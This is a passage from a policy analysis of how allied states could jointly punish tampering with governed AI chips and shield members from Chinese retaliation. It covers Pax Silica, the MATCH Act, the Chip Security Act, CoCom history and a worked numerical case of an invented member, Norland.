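Even with a legal ban, goods might reach China. Katada (2026), in *Managing the Challenges of the Global Economy Without Breaking It*, warns that companies with global networks find many ways around such barriers. A dealer could sell Japanese silver powder to a firm in a third country, which could resell it to China. The allies would have to check final users abroad, as they already do for advanced chips.

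Export bans also concentrate the cost on a few companies and regions. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that import restrictions spread the cost more widely, but take longer to work and depend on other markets imposing them too. Governments that chose export bans might therefore have to compensate their own exporters as well as the ally under pressure.

### Would unaffected allies act?

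Cha expects some allies to free-ride and small states to fear that China will target them as the weakest link. China might also offer members cheap digital infrastructure in exchange for leaving the group. To counter these problems, Cha proposes that the larger members set up a compensation fund and open alternative markets.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner, responding to an earlier essay by Cha, distrusts any plan that depends on "political will". Most countries in East Asia want good relations with both Washington and Beijing. In a 2022 survey of Southeast Asian elites that Drezner cites, 57 per cent said they would choose the United States if forced to take sides, and 43 per cent China. Drezner adds that Cha's plan is more likely to succeed because it relies more on Europe.

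Katada, writing in July 2026, still finds most Asian economies reluctant to name China as an enemy, because their factories belong to the same production networks. She also thinks members would struggle to agree on a trigger for retaliation, since China rarely announces its coercion.

### How many allies must join before joining pays

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) model how an ally's choice depends on what the others do. In their example, the United States pressures Denmark over Greenland, and each NATO member decides whether to help resist. Those that help share the burden equally.

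Suppose n other members join. With simpler symbols than the authors use, one more member does better by joining if

v + h − c/(n + 1) > w − p × n/N

Here v is the value the member places on upholding the rule against coercion, and h is the value it places on helping a fellow member. The response has a total cost of c, shared by n + 1 members. A member that stays out gains w by keeping quiet but loses some reputation. This loss grows with the share of the alliance's N members that have joined the response, reaching p if all of them join.

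The threshold is easiest to find if reputation does not matter, so that p is zero. Moving w to the left and the cost to the right gives

v + h − w > c/(n + 1)

If v + h is larger than w, the condition becomes

n + 1 > c/(v + h − w)

Suppose v is 4, h is 1, w is 3 and c is 11, all in billions of euros. The right-hand side is then 11/2, or 5.5, so at least six members must take part. Our member therefore joins only if it expects at least five others to join.

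Reputation lowers this number. The table assumes an alliance of ten, with p at 3 in the last column.

| Others who join | Value of joining | Value of staying out if reputation does not matter | Value of staying out if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

With reputation at stake, our member needs only three others. Adl and Williams also give a shortcut formula, but it is rough and would put the threshold here at nearly seven.

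If all ten members have these preferences, the alliance can end up with every member joining because each expects the others to join, or with none joining because each expects the others to stay out. Early commitments can therefore matter a great deal. Adl and Williams interpret Denmark's 42 billion kroner of new Arctic defence spending as an attempt to show that at least one member will act.

A compensation fund like Cha's could also help. If it covered 5 billion of the 11 billion, the members would share only 6 billion. If our member had no concern for reputation, it would then need three others instead of five.

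The result depends heavily on the assumption that a member that stays out gets none of v, even if the others uphold the rule. In Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances, it would get that benefit without contributing. If our member gained the full 4 billion while staying out, it would not join even when all nine others did, because joining would be worth 3.9 billion and staying out would be worth 4.3 billion after subtracting the damage to its reputation.

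A coalition could make the optimistic version more realistic by reserving some benefits, such as stockpiled minerals and compensation, for members that had joined earlier responses. It could not easily exclude anyone from the wider benefit of less coercion.

Adl and Williams tested their ideas in 3,604 games in which eight AI language models played governments. All eight became more aggressive when the instructions emphasised possible American coercion. This is evidence of how the models respond to a prompt, but it does not establish where the threshold lies for real governments. The Greenland case is also unusually difficult for an alliance because its strongest member is applying the pressure. If an outside state were applying it, that member could lead the resistance.

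### Missed coercion and false alarms

Allies that have agreed to act together still need to decide when coercion has occurred. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, compares voting rules by how often they lead a coalition to leave a real attack unanswered or to retaliate when there was none. Aambø wrote about military deterrence, but allies could make both mistakes in trade, by ignoring disguised coercion or punishing a genuine food safety measure.

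Suppose each of a coalition's four members has a 75 per cent chance of voting to respond if coercion is real, and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. The table applies Aambø's formula to these figures, which come from one of the paper's examples.

| Votes needed | Real coercion that gets no response | False alarms that lead to retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 5.1% | 5.2% |
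| 3 of 4 | 26.2% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 4 | 68.4% | 0.01% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false alarms, but it also means the coalition fails to answer more than two-thirds of real cases of coercion, even though each member is fairly reliable.

The coercing state knows the voting rule and weighs what it could gain against the cost of joint retaliation. If R is the chance of a response, coercion pays when

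(1 − R) × gain > R × cost

which is the same as

R < gain/(gain + cost)

When two votes are enough, R is about 0.95, so coercion is worthwhile only if the possible gain is almost 19 times the cost of retaliation. When the vote must be unanimous, R is about 0.32, and a gain of just under half that cost is enough.

Aambø tried seven ways of weighting four members' votes in 14 imagined settings. Equal votes worked best on average, and letting one member decide for everyone worked worst. With equal votes, the best threshold was usually two votes out of four, which Aambø calls majority rule, although it is only half. Under this rule, members retaliated against about 92 per cent of real attacks and in about 12 per cent of false alarms, excluding one setting in which they were almost guessing.

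"Best" here means the largest difference between those two percentages, so both kinds of mistake count equally. Governments may give false alarms more weight, since one could start a trade war. In the four-member example, if real and false cases were equally common, requiring three votes would be better once a false alarm did more than about four times as much harm as a missed case.

Aambø also assumes that members judge independently and vote honestly. Real allies share intelligence, so they may all make the same mistake, and they may vote against a response to protect their exporters. If the coercing state frightened one of the four members into always voting no, the chance of a response would fall to zero under unanimity, but only from 95 to 84 per cent under a two-vote rule.

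The model also assumes that members carry out the coalition's decisions. But a government that loses the vote may refuse to restrict its exports, and then the critical number of participants matters again. EU governments avoid part of this problem because counter-measures under the Anti-Coercion Instrument bind even those that voted against them.

### Could the threat widen the conflict?

Drezner expects China to test any new coalition at least once to see whether its members would carry out their threat. The members would then have to retaliate, which would be expensive, or admit that the threat was empty. Katada fears an economic arms race that could split the world economy.

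Recent experience partly supports both Katada and the advocates of retaliation. Teer found that China repeatedly answered American restrictions with more mineral controls. But the European Council on Foreign Relations credits rapid American counter-measures with producing the truce of October 2025, while acknowledging that American trade and technology policy had provoked the escalation. The United States also made concessions, and it is much larger than most members of a chip governance coalition.

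The Council recommends that Europe "escalate to negotiate". It ranks possible measures on a ten-step scale, from private warnings and investigations to an almost complete break in trade. Starting near the bottom gives both sides a chance to settle, but it also gives the coercing state time to adapt.

The same paper raises the possibility that China currently has the advantage in any escalation, because Western armed forces depend on its rare earths. If so, allies would need to stockpile minerals before making a serious threat. Otherwise, they might have to give up before a ban on machine sales started to hurt Chinese industry.

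### Is coercion effective enough to need deterring?

Drezner also doubts that China has gained much from coercion. China has won short-term concessions, such as silence on human rights, but most of its targets have kept their alliances. Cha thinks these concessions show that coercion works. For example, after China had restricted trade with South Korea and Germany, both stayed silent when it imposed a security law on Hong Kong in 2020. Their silence may have had other causes, though, and Drezner would call it a small gain anyway.

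In the CSIS report *Deny, Deflect, Deter*, Reynolds and Goodman (2023) came to a similar view after studying eight Chinese coercion campaigns since 2010, against countries including Norway, Australia and Lithuania. They found limited damage to the targets' overall economies and concluded that the coercion was "not very effective". It even encouraged some targets to diversify their trade and move closer to the United States.

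In an article for The Hill, Goodman and Reynolds warned that punishing China directly "may feel good" but was unlikely to stop its coercion. They therefore prefer to make coercion fail by having governments reduce their dependence on China beforehand and give targeted relief to affected companies afterwards.

The mineral controls of 2025 weaken the CSIS finding more than they weaken Drezner's objection. In many earlier cases China refused to buy a product, and exporters could look for other customers, as Australian winemakers did. A manufacturer that cannot get dysprosium from China may have no other seller. The limited national damage from a ban on wine or salmon is therefore weak evidence of how much damage a long cut in rare earth supplies would do.

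In 2025 China gained concessions as well as silence. The United States delayed its Affiliates Rule as part of its truce with China. China also pressed the EU to drop its tariffs on electric cars and some EU export controls in return for rare earths. A state punished for chip tampering would want similar concessions.

Drezner may still be right about the long run, because the controls have pushed governments to look for minerals elsewhere. But a government deciding whether to punish tampering may have only a few weeks' supply of them. The kind of relief Reynolds and Goodman recommend can help a winemaker find new customers in that time, but it cannot do much for a magnet factory if China is the only country that refines enough of the metal it needs.

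## Pax Silica, the MATCH Act and the state of the chip coalition

Collective retaliation needs a group of allies that has already agreed on what to defend. For AI chips, the closest thing to such a group is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. It includes many of the states that a chip governance coalition would need, but they have not agreed on common chip rules or on penalties for breaking them. The US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would press allies to stop selling certain chipmaking machines to China.

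### Who has joined Pax Silica

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories as of August 2026. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until 23 June 2026, the same day the European Commission signed for the EU. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that the Netherlands had waited so that it could move together with its European partners.

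The members therefore include the home states of ASML and of all three big makers of high-speed memory. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, joined some of the launch sessions but has not signed, and neither have France and Canada. A coalition without Taiwan would still need the Taiwanese government's help to cut off an offender's chips. China could then retaliate against Taiwan, which would have no claim to any help the members had promised one another.

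Many of the newer signatories, such as Paraguay and Kazakhstan, make no advanced chips. They could still supply minerals or stop smugglers from using their ports. But if they all had a veto, a punished state could easily block the coalition.

### What the signatories promise

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) includes the full declaration, which is short and non-binding. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to work together on everything from mineral refining to AI models. They also "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

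The passage most relevant to enforcement is about cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies, so each state keeps its own rules. The signatories set no conditions on who may hold AI chips and do not mention tampering.

They do not promise to help a member that suffers retaliation. They come closest when they state an intention to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market policies and practices, by which they mainly mean subsidised overcapacity and dumping. A member could cite this passage when asking for help against a Chinese export ban, but the others would be free to refuse.

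Pax Silica attracts members by offering access to technology. In 2025 the United States withdrew its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many AI chips most countries could buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees Pax Silica as a complete reversal of that approach and noted in March that the initiative had no licensing requirements yet. This makes it easy to join, so signing does not show that a government would accept losses to enforce a rule.

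In November 2026 the United States and nine partners went a little further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to secure AI infrastructure and protect sensitive technologies. They planned five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Permanent groups could prepare common evidence standards or lists of vulnerable imports, which would help members estimate q, the added chance of retaliation, and L, the loss it would cause.

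Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and questions how governments will finance and monitor them. Even if the whole fund went to compensation, which nobody has proposed, it would be less than 2 percent of the $16 billion that donors pledged to states harmed by the Gulf crisis.

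### What the MATCH Act would require

Four U.S. senators from both parties introduced the Senate version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in April 2026. The bill covers chipmaking machines, so it would apply long before anyone could tamper with a finished chip. Its targets include ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print circuits using deep-ultraviolet light and a film of water. ASML's most advanced machines, which use a different light source, have been off limits to China since 2019.

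Under the House version of the MATCH Act, published by the U.S. Congress, federal agencies would have 60 days from enactment to identify chokepoints in the supply of chipmaking equipment, and would do so again every year. Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, according to a supporter's summary, FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026). If both periods began at enactment, allies would have about three months left after the agencies finished their first list.

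That would be fast by past standards. The United States announced its main controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Japan's matching controls took effect nine months later, in July 2023, and the Dutch ones took effect after eleven months, in September.

The bill would not fine an ally that missed the deadline. Instead, the United States would impose the controls itself on that ally's companies, using the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule Washington claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron both depend on such technology. If they kept servicing machines in China in breach of the rule, they could lose access to American technology, pay fines or even have assets seized, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

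The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but supporters hoped to pass it with the annual defence bill. Congress was due to vote in mid-December, and Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) put the chance of rejection at almost nil as long as the two bills stayed linked. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles the Senate version, backed a set of chip bills for the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the president signed the act on 20 December, the 150 days would end on 19 May 2027.

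A signature in late December would also come shortly before China's pause on its broader rare earth controls ends. That would give Beijing a reason to let the controls take effect, perhaps against allies too.

### Who pays for chip controls now

The bill's sponsors think the costs are divided unfairly. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says the bill is meant to close gaps that let China buy advanced tools from suppliers outside the United States and put American producers at a disadvantage. Representative Rich McCormick wants allies to stand "shoulder-to-shoulder" with the United States, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Baumgartner's office.

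The sponsors are in effect accusing allies of free-riding. American toolmakers give up sales to keep better chips from China's military, while their foreign competitors can sell to the same customers. Washington has usually tightened its controls first and given the Dutch and Japanese time to follow. ChinaTalk writes that Congress now thinks this grace period is over.

The argument is strongest where companies compete directly. An American firm that stops selling etching machines to a Chinese factory may lose the order to Tokyo Electron, and China gets the machine anyway. The argument is weaker for immersion lithography, because no American company makes comparable machines. When ASML loses these sales, the Netherlands takes a loss that has no American equivalent.

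The loss could be large. China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, or about 9.5 billion euros, and the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Gore-Langton reports that the machines the bill targets make up about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue. A fifth of its 2025 sales is roughly 6.5 billion euros. The national loss would be smaller, because ASML would save the cost of making the machines and could sell some of them elsewhere.

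A fair comparison would also include sales the United States has given up and losses from Chinese retaliation, but nobody has agreed on one. Without an agreed comparison, Washington can cite ASML's Chinese revenue as proof that the Dutch have given up too little, and the Dutch can cite the same figure to show how much more they would have to give up.

### European resistance

On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" because it was unilateral and "extra-jurisdictional", according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). Dutch and European officials also think it would speed up China's work on rival machines. If they are right, the benefit that depends on an ally's participation (B) would shrink over time. Jetten planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami and announced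 a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

President Macron, speaking beside Jetten in Paris, said Europe "must show solidarity when a member state is subjected to economic pressure". He did not name the United States or say what solidarity would involve. His trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, told Bloomberg that all EU instruments remained available but that France would not "react impulsively". The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, thought a joint European response would be important if the bill passed.

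The MATCH Act comes close to economic coercion as the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument defines it, because it would threaten a Dutch company's trade unless the Dutch government changed its export policy. The United States would reply that it was protecting its security, and the EU would have to consider that. Still, the EU might first use the instrument, which could protect European states that punish tampering, against the United States, the coalition's likely leader.

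The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, accepts the purpose of the controls but says that among allies they "must be agreed, not imposed". Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that he also insists there is "no leakage" from Europe's own controls. American officials disagree, and in June they alleged that one of ASML's most advanced machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and the US government has published no evidence. The allies have not settled this dispute over a machine the size of a bus, and they would probably find it even harder to agree that someone has altered a chip.

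### Pressure to join is different from protection

American pressure adds a cost for staying out. If P stands for that cost, an ally takes part when

B + P > A + q × L × (1 − s) × (1 − k)

The right-hand side has not changed, so the ally is as exposed to retaliation as before.

Suppose an ally would gain 1 billion euros from taking part (B), lose 2 billion in sales (A) and expect to lose another 1.5 billion through retaliation. It would be 2.5 billion worse off, so it would stay out. If Washington threatened it with a loss of 3 billion, it would join, but it would still lose 2.5 billion. If the other allies instead eliminated the risk of retaliation, it would lose only 1 billion, which they could cover by compensating it for half of its lost sales.

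The MATCH Act creates a further difficulty because the United States would impose the controls even if the ally refused. The ally would lose the 2 billion in sales and get the benefit either way. By refusing, it might persuade China that the controls were not its choice and avoid the expected 1.5 billion in retaliation. It would comply willingly only if refusing did more than 1.5 billion in damage to its relations with Washington. But China might not accept the excuse, and an ally that refused would lose its say over which exports receive licences.

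The bill does not appear to offer allies any of the four kinds of protection. The Dutch have tried to protect themselves by continuing to talk to both the United States and China. Sjoerdsma signed the Pax Silica Declaration during a trip he made mainly to lobby against the MATCH Act. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands wanted to make its own decisions on export controls, and he and his Chinese counterpart reaffirmed the importance of consulting each other about them.

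### What allies can do under their own laws

The main chip-producing allies can all stop some exports without an American order. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods lets member states add their own controls for reasons of public security, and the Netherlands has used this power for immersion lithography machines. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its licensing list in 2023 under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. After the invasion of Ukraine, South Korea restricted more exports to Russia and Belarus than the international control lists required. In 2025 Taiwan began requiring licences for sales of controlled technology to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC.

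None of these allies has a rule as broad as the foreign direct product rule. The Netherlands can block exports of lithography machines, but it has no comparable power over the chips TSMC makes with them in Taiwan. The United States has also barred its citizens from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and most allies have no equally broad rule for their engineers.

Services are another gap, because export laws mostly concern goods, software and technical knowledge that cross a border. A coalition might want to close an offender's cloud accounts or refuse to renew the licences its chips need to run. Neither step would move computers across a border, so some governments would probably need new laws first.

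A European government that justified a penalty on public security grounds would have to argue that further supplies to the offender were dangerous, and a company could challenge that claim in court. The argument seems reasonable if the offender has disabled safeguards on thousands of AI chips, but it is harder to make when the penalty is a ban on something unrelated to chips.

Until allies fill these gaps, a coalition would depend on American law for its widest penalties, which Washington could impose or lift without its partners' agreement.

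### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act comes closer to addressing tampering than any other American bill now under discussion. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the commerce secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered AI chips sent abroad, so that officials could reliably check whether anyone had diverted them (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

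The mechanism could be a signal that reveals the chip's location or a periodic inspection. Newsroom America lists company attestations as a third option. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, so the law would not guarantee automatic location checks. Rehman objects that inspections need not be random, and that predictable ones would give smugglers time to prepare. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent this.

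In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, says staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could meet them. Like the MATCH Act, the bill was still under negotiation for the defence package in November.

As introduced in May 2025, it would also require licensed exporters to tell the Commerce Department promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that it had gone to another user or that someone had tampered with it, including by trying to disable or fool the location check.

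Such reports would be useful evidence, but they would not by themselves produce a joint response. If Nvidia learned that a foreign state laboratory had altered 500 chips, it would inform the US government, which could stop further American sales. The reporting duty would not require the US to share the evidence with South Korea or the Netherlands, and no joint body exists to confirm the finding or set a penalty. South Korea would have to decide alone whether to withhold memory chips, with no promise of help if the offender retaliated.

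A seller also has a reason not to look too closely, since it could lose a customer by reporting what it finds. Coalition inspectors would not have this conflict of interest.

| | Pax Silica Declaration | MATCH Act | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Signed, non-binding | Bill | Bill |
| Main subject | Supply chains for AI | Chipmaking machines sold to China | Location and diversion of exported AI chips |
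| Who must act | Nobody is obliged to | Allied governments | US officials and exporters |
| If they do not | No penalty | US controls on allied companies | Penalties under US law |
| Agreed international penalty for tampering | None | None | None |
| Promise of help against retaliation | None | None known | None known |

### What CoCom did about unequal costs

Western allies had a permanent body for disputes like these during the Cold War. From 1950 to 1994 the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, met in Paris and agreed on lists of goods its members would not sell to communist countries. It was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

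Western Europe had more trade to lose than the United States, so members argued constantly over the length of the lists and asked for exceptions to sell particular goods. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions that applied to China but not to the Soviet Union, and others soon followed.

Washington also used pressure during the Cold War. The Battle Act of 1951 allowed it to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, though presidents generally made exceptions. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France and Britain ordered their companies to deliver it, and Reagan gave up within five months. The MATCH Act could cause a similar conflict, although ASML would find it much harder to do without American technology than the pipeline suppliers did.

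CoCom's members also had less to fear from retaliation than the chip coalition's members do. The Soviet Union bought and sold relatively little in the West, and the United States protected most members militarily. China can withhold minerals that allied factories need within weeks.

A chip governance coalition might want to copy CoCom's rule that members, including the United States, generally needed one another's consent to sell goods on the strictest list. Today Washington does not need its allies' consent to permit sales to China, such as those of Nvidia's H200 chips, or to trade controls away, as it did with the Affiliates Rule. An ally could lose a market by supporting American controls that Washington then bargains away.

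Washington would be unlikely to accept a Dutch veto over Nvidia's sales, but members might find it easier to agree on a milder rule. Any member could permit a restricted sale after giving notice, but the others could then relax a control of similar value. The United States would have to consider which Dutch or Japanese restrictions it might lose before it approved another shipment of chips.

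## Would these protections make members punish tampering? A worked case

None of the cases so far combined a penalty for chip tampering with all four kinds of protection, so each gives only part of the answer.

| Case | Trigger for a joint response | Duty to act | Money or stocks committed | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia, 2025 | None | None | None | China retaliated in 4 days; carmakers needed about 3 months | Exports resumed after a US–China deal; the Dutch suspended their order |
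| G7 platform, since 2023 | None fixed | None | None | No deadline | Statements, but no known counter-measures for Japan |
| EU Anti-Coercion Instrument, since 2023 | Two votes by qualified majority | Counter-measures bind every member once adopted | No fund yet | Up to about 15 months | Never used |
| Oil agreement, since 1974 | Loss of 7% of supply | Binding | 60, later 90, days of net imports | About 3 weeks | Six joint releases, none through mandatory sharing |
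| League of Nations against Italy, 1935–1936 | Ruling that Italy had broken the Covenant | Binding, but of no fixed amount | None | About 2 weeks to agree sanctions | Sanctions lifted after Italy's conquest |
| Gulf crisis group, 1990–1991 | None; donors chose whom to help | None | $16.2 billion pledged | $10.4 billion pledged within 3 months | 65% paid by October 1991 |
| Pax Silica, since 2025 | None | None | None | No timetable | No common chip rules or penalties |

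Allies have used triggers most readily for events that nobody could hide, such as a drop in oil deliveries or Italy's invasion of Ethiopia, to which the League responded. Where a coercing state could deny its purpose, allies either set no trigger, as in the G7, or have not yet used the one they set, as in the EU. A chip governance coalition would face this difficulty twice, because the accused state could deny both the tampering and the later retaliation.

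A written duty to help has also been a poor predictor of which states would pay. The League's members had such a duty but created no fund. The Gulf donors contributed without one because they feared Iraq and were under pressure from the United States. A member of a chip coalition should therefore trust money already in a fund more than a promise of mutual support.

The range of offences a coalition punishes matters too. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of the Cold War export controls under CoCom, finds that expanding the controls over time weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. A coalition that punished only deliberate tampering would ask less of its members than one that also punished late paperwork.

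No government in these cases is known to have imposed a penalty because it had insurance from its allies. Any claim about what a coalition member would do is therefore an inference, and an invented case makes its steps easier to check.

### Altered chips and a private warning

Suppose ten states form a coalition and sell governed AI chips to a large trading partner, on condition that it leaves the safeguards alone. Inspectors visit one of the partner's data centres and examine 400 chips, picked at random from 20,000. In 12 of them, the circuit that checks the chip's licence no longer works as designed. The planned penalty is to stop selling the partner new chips and spare parts.

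One member, Norland, makes a component that the accused state cannot easily buy elsewhere. Norland's factories depend on the accused state for a mineral.

The accused state denies tampering with the chips. It says that heat damaged them, or that a dealer altered them before delivery. Its ambassador then privately tells Norland's trade minister that mineral exports depend on mutual trust.

Norland gets little warning, but more than China usually gives. *Just Do It* (2024), which draws on Chinese-language sources, finds that China rarely threatens sanctions and usually imposes them without an announcement. The EU can prepare counter-measures when another state makes a threat, but ministers could argue for weeks over whether a remark about trust counts as a threat.

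The coalition must find that the accused state tampered with the chips before it can punish that state. If minerals later stop arriving, it must also find that the restriction is retaliation before it can protect Norland. If it is wrong about the tampering, it will punish an innocent customer, and if it mistakes an ordinary customs delay for retaliation, it could start a trade war.

The normal fault rate can help inspectors judge whether the chips were tampered with. If one chip in a thousand normally develops this fault, inspectors should expect 0.4 faulty chips in a sample of 400. Twelve independent faults would practically never occur by chance. But all 12 chips could come from one bad batch, so inspectors should compare them with chips from the same production run that never left the factory.

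Showing who altered the chips is harder. Seals and delivery records may show whether a dealer had the opportunity. A second laboratory, preferably in a member state that competes with neither side's chip industry, could repeat the physical tests. Some doubt would probably remain about whether the government ordered the tampering or a company did it alone.

### How slow licensing hides retaliation

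Suppose the coalition imposes the penalty on 1 March. Over the next few weeks, the accused state asks Norland's importers for more documents, and export licences that used to take one month now take three. Some shipments still arrive, and no official mentions chips.

Real delays can look much like this. China officially allows 45 days to process applications to export controlled rare earths, but a decision can take months. Arcesati and Junusova (2025), in *Beijing’s rare-earths export licensing system*, consider two explanations: the commerce ministry has too few staff and must consult other agencies, and delays give Beijing leverage that it can deny using. In the short term, a delay can disrupt European production as much as a refusal.

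Porylo's *China Export Controls Concerning* describes a European Chamber survey in which 40 per cent of respondents said approval took longer than the official 45 days. The controls also added more than two months to delivery times for 40 per cent of companies. If waits like these are common, Norland's three-month wait proves little by itself.

Even importers may not know whether supplies have stopped. In *Japan seeks support as fears rise over China's rare earth grip*, a person familiar with sourcing at a Japanese electronics company said in January 2026 that Chinese customs approvals had slowed but not stopped. The same week, people familiar with the matter said China had effectively stopped reviewing licence applications for Japan, according to investingLive's *China curbs rare earth exports to Japan* (2026).

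The situation at Proterial, a large Japanese magnet maker, became clear only after several months. The company could still get licences for some rare earths before November 2025 but could get none by July 2026, according to a Nikkei report republished in 华侨网's *日本：这四个月，从中国进口，零* (2026).

The OECD's *Trade Impacts of Economic Coercion* (2024) looks for warning signs of coercion, much as anti-corruption investigators look for signs of corruption. One is a sudden, unexplained fall in trade in a few strategic products but not others. Another is a fall in exports of a product to one country while other buyers still receive it. A third is several restrictions in quick succession, soon after a political dispute.

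China's rare earth exports to Japan followed this pattern in 2010. Japan normally took about half of them, but during a diplomatic dispute its share fell to 18 per cent in October and 11 per cent in November. Exports recovered in December, after the dispute ended.

The signs were also strong in January 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Xi Is Testing Japan’s Ties With Trump in Latest Trade Battle* (2026), China opened an anti-dumping investigation into a Japanese chipmaking material hours after it tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan.

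But China's trade figures for July and August 2026 came out about three weeks after each month ended. On that timetable, Norland's allies would see the March figures around 20 April and the April figures around 20 May, 80 days after the penalty.

Members would be wise to wait for more than one month of data. In July 2026 China's magnet exports to Japan fell by 52.2 per cent from a year earlier, while its magnet exports worldwide fell by only 3.6 per cent, according to News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*. The July figures look like pressure on Japan, but in August Japan received 212 tonnes, almost twice as much as in July, according to China Economic Review.

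Trade categories can also be too broad. ANKASAM's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* reports that Chinese data showed dysprosium and terbium shipments to Japan had stopped, but that the effect on three other controlled rare earths was unclear.

Companies could report delays much sooner, but the OECD warns that they may be reluctant to do so. Norland's importers, for example, might fear losing the licences they still had. The EU's regulation on coercion therefore requires a secure reporting tool and lets the Commission protect a company's identity. But if the Commission publishes a request for information, it must also tell the other country that it has begun an examination.

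The coalition could avoid much of the delay with a trigger based on quantities, like the one in the oil agreement. If a severe shortage occurred soon after the penalty, the coalition would open the stockpile and pay an advance from the compensation fund. Only counter-measures would have to wait for evidence of motive. Automatic penalties agreed beforehand would speed up the response to tampering, but the allies would still have to work out why the mineral shipments had stopped.

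### Norland's decision in numbers

Norland can now apply the rule for the decision to punish:

B > A + q × L × (1 − s) × (1 − k)

The right-hand side is Norland's expected cost. All the values here are invented, and amounts are in billions of euros.

Norland values the difference its participation makes at 3 (B). It would lose 1 in component sales (A). Joining the penalty would raise the chance of retaliation by 60 percentage points (q = 0.6), and Norland would lose 10 from retaliation if it had no protection (L).

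| Norland's situation | q | L | s | k | Expected cost | Does it punish when B is 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | No |
| Stocks prevent 40% of the loss | 0.6 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.6 | No |
| Allies also repay half the rest | 0.6 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Norland expects only a quarter back | 0.6 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 3.7 | No |
| A joint threat then makes retaliation less likely | 0.4 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 2.8 | Yes |
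| The joint threat also leads to escalation | 0.4 | 14 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 3.5 | No |

Stocks reduce the expected cost the most, from 7 to 4.6, but Norland still won't punish without compensation. If the allies repay half of the remaining loss, Norland is only slightly better off punishing than staying out.

That advantage disappears if Norland doubts that the allies will pay. Suppose the fund covers half the remaining loss, but only if the allies accept that the mineral restriction is retaliation. If Norland thinks they are as likely to reject this as to accept it, it can expect to recover only a quarter of that loss, and its expected cost rises to 3.7. The prospect of disguised retaliation can therefore affect Norland's decision before the accused state has blocked any shipments.

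A slow finding can have a similar effect. Suppose the loss left after using stocks builds up evenly over a year, and the fund repays half of whatever Norland loses after the finding. If the finding takes four months, the fund repays only a third of the whole loss, and the expected cost is 3.4. Norland would punish only if it expected a finding within about 40 days, which is less than the 45 days China officially allows for a single licence. The coalition could solve this by backdating payments, although companies might still run short of cash while they waited.

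Norland might also be willing to punish if a joint threat lowered q. Wolf examined such a threat with a model of world trade. In the model, China restricts exports of high-tech equipment to the EU, and the EU either gives in or imposes equal restrictions on China. Each side will accept income losses only up to a political limit.

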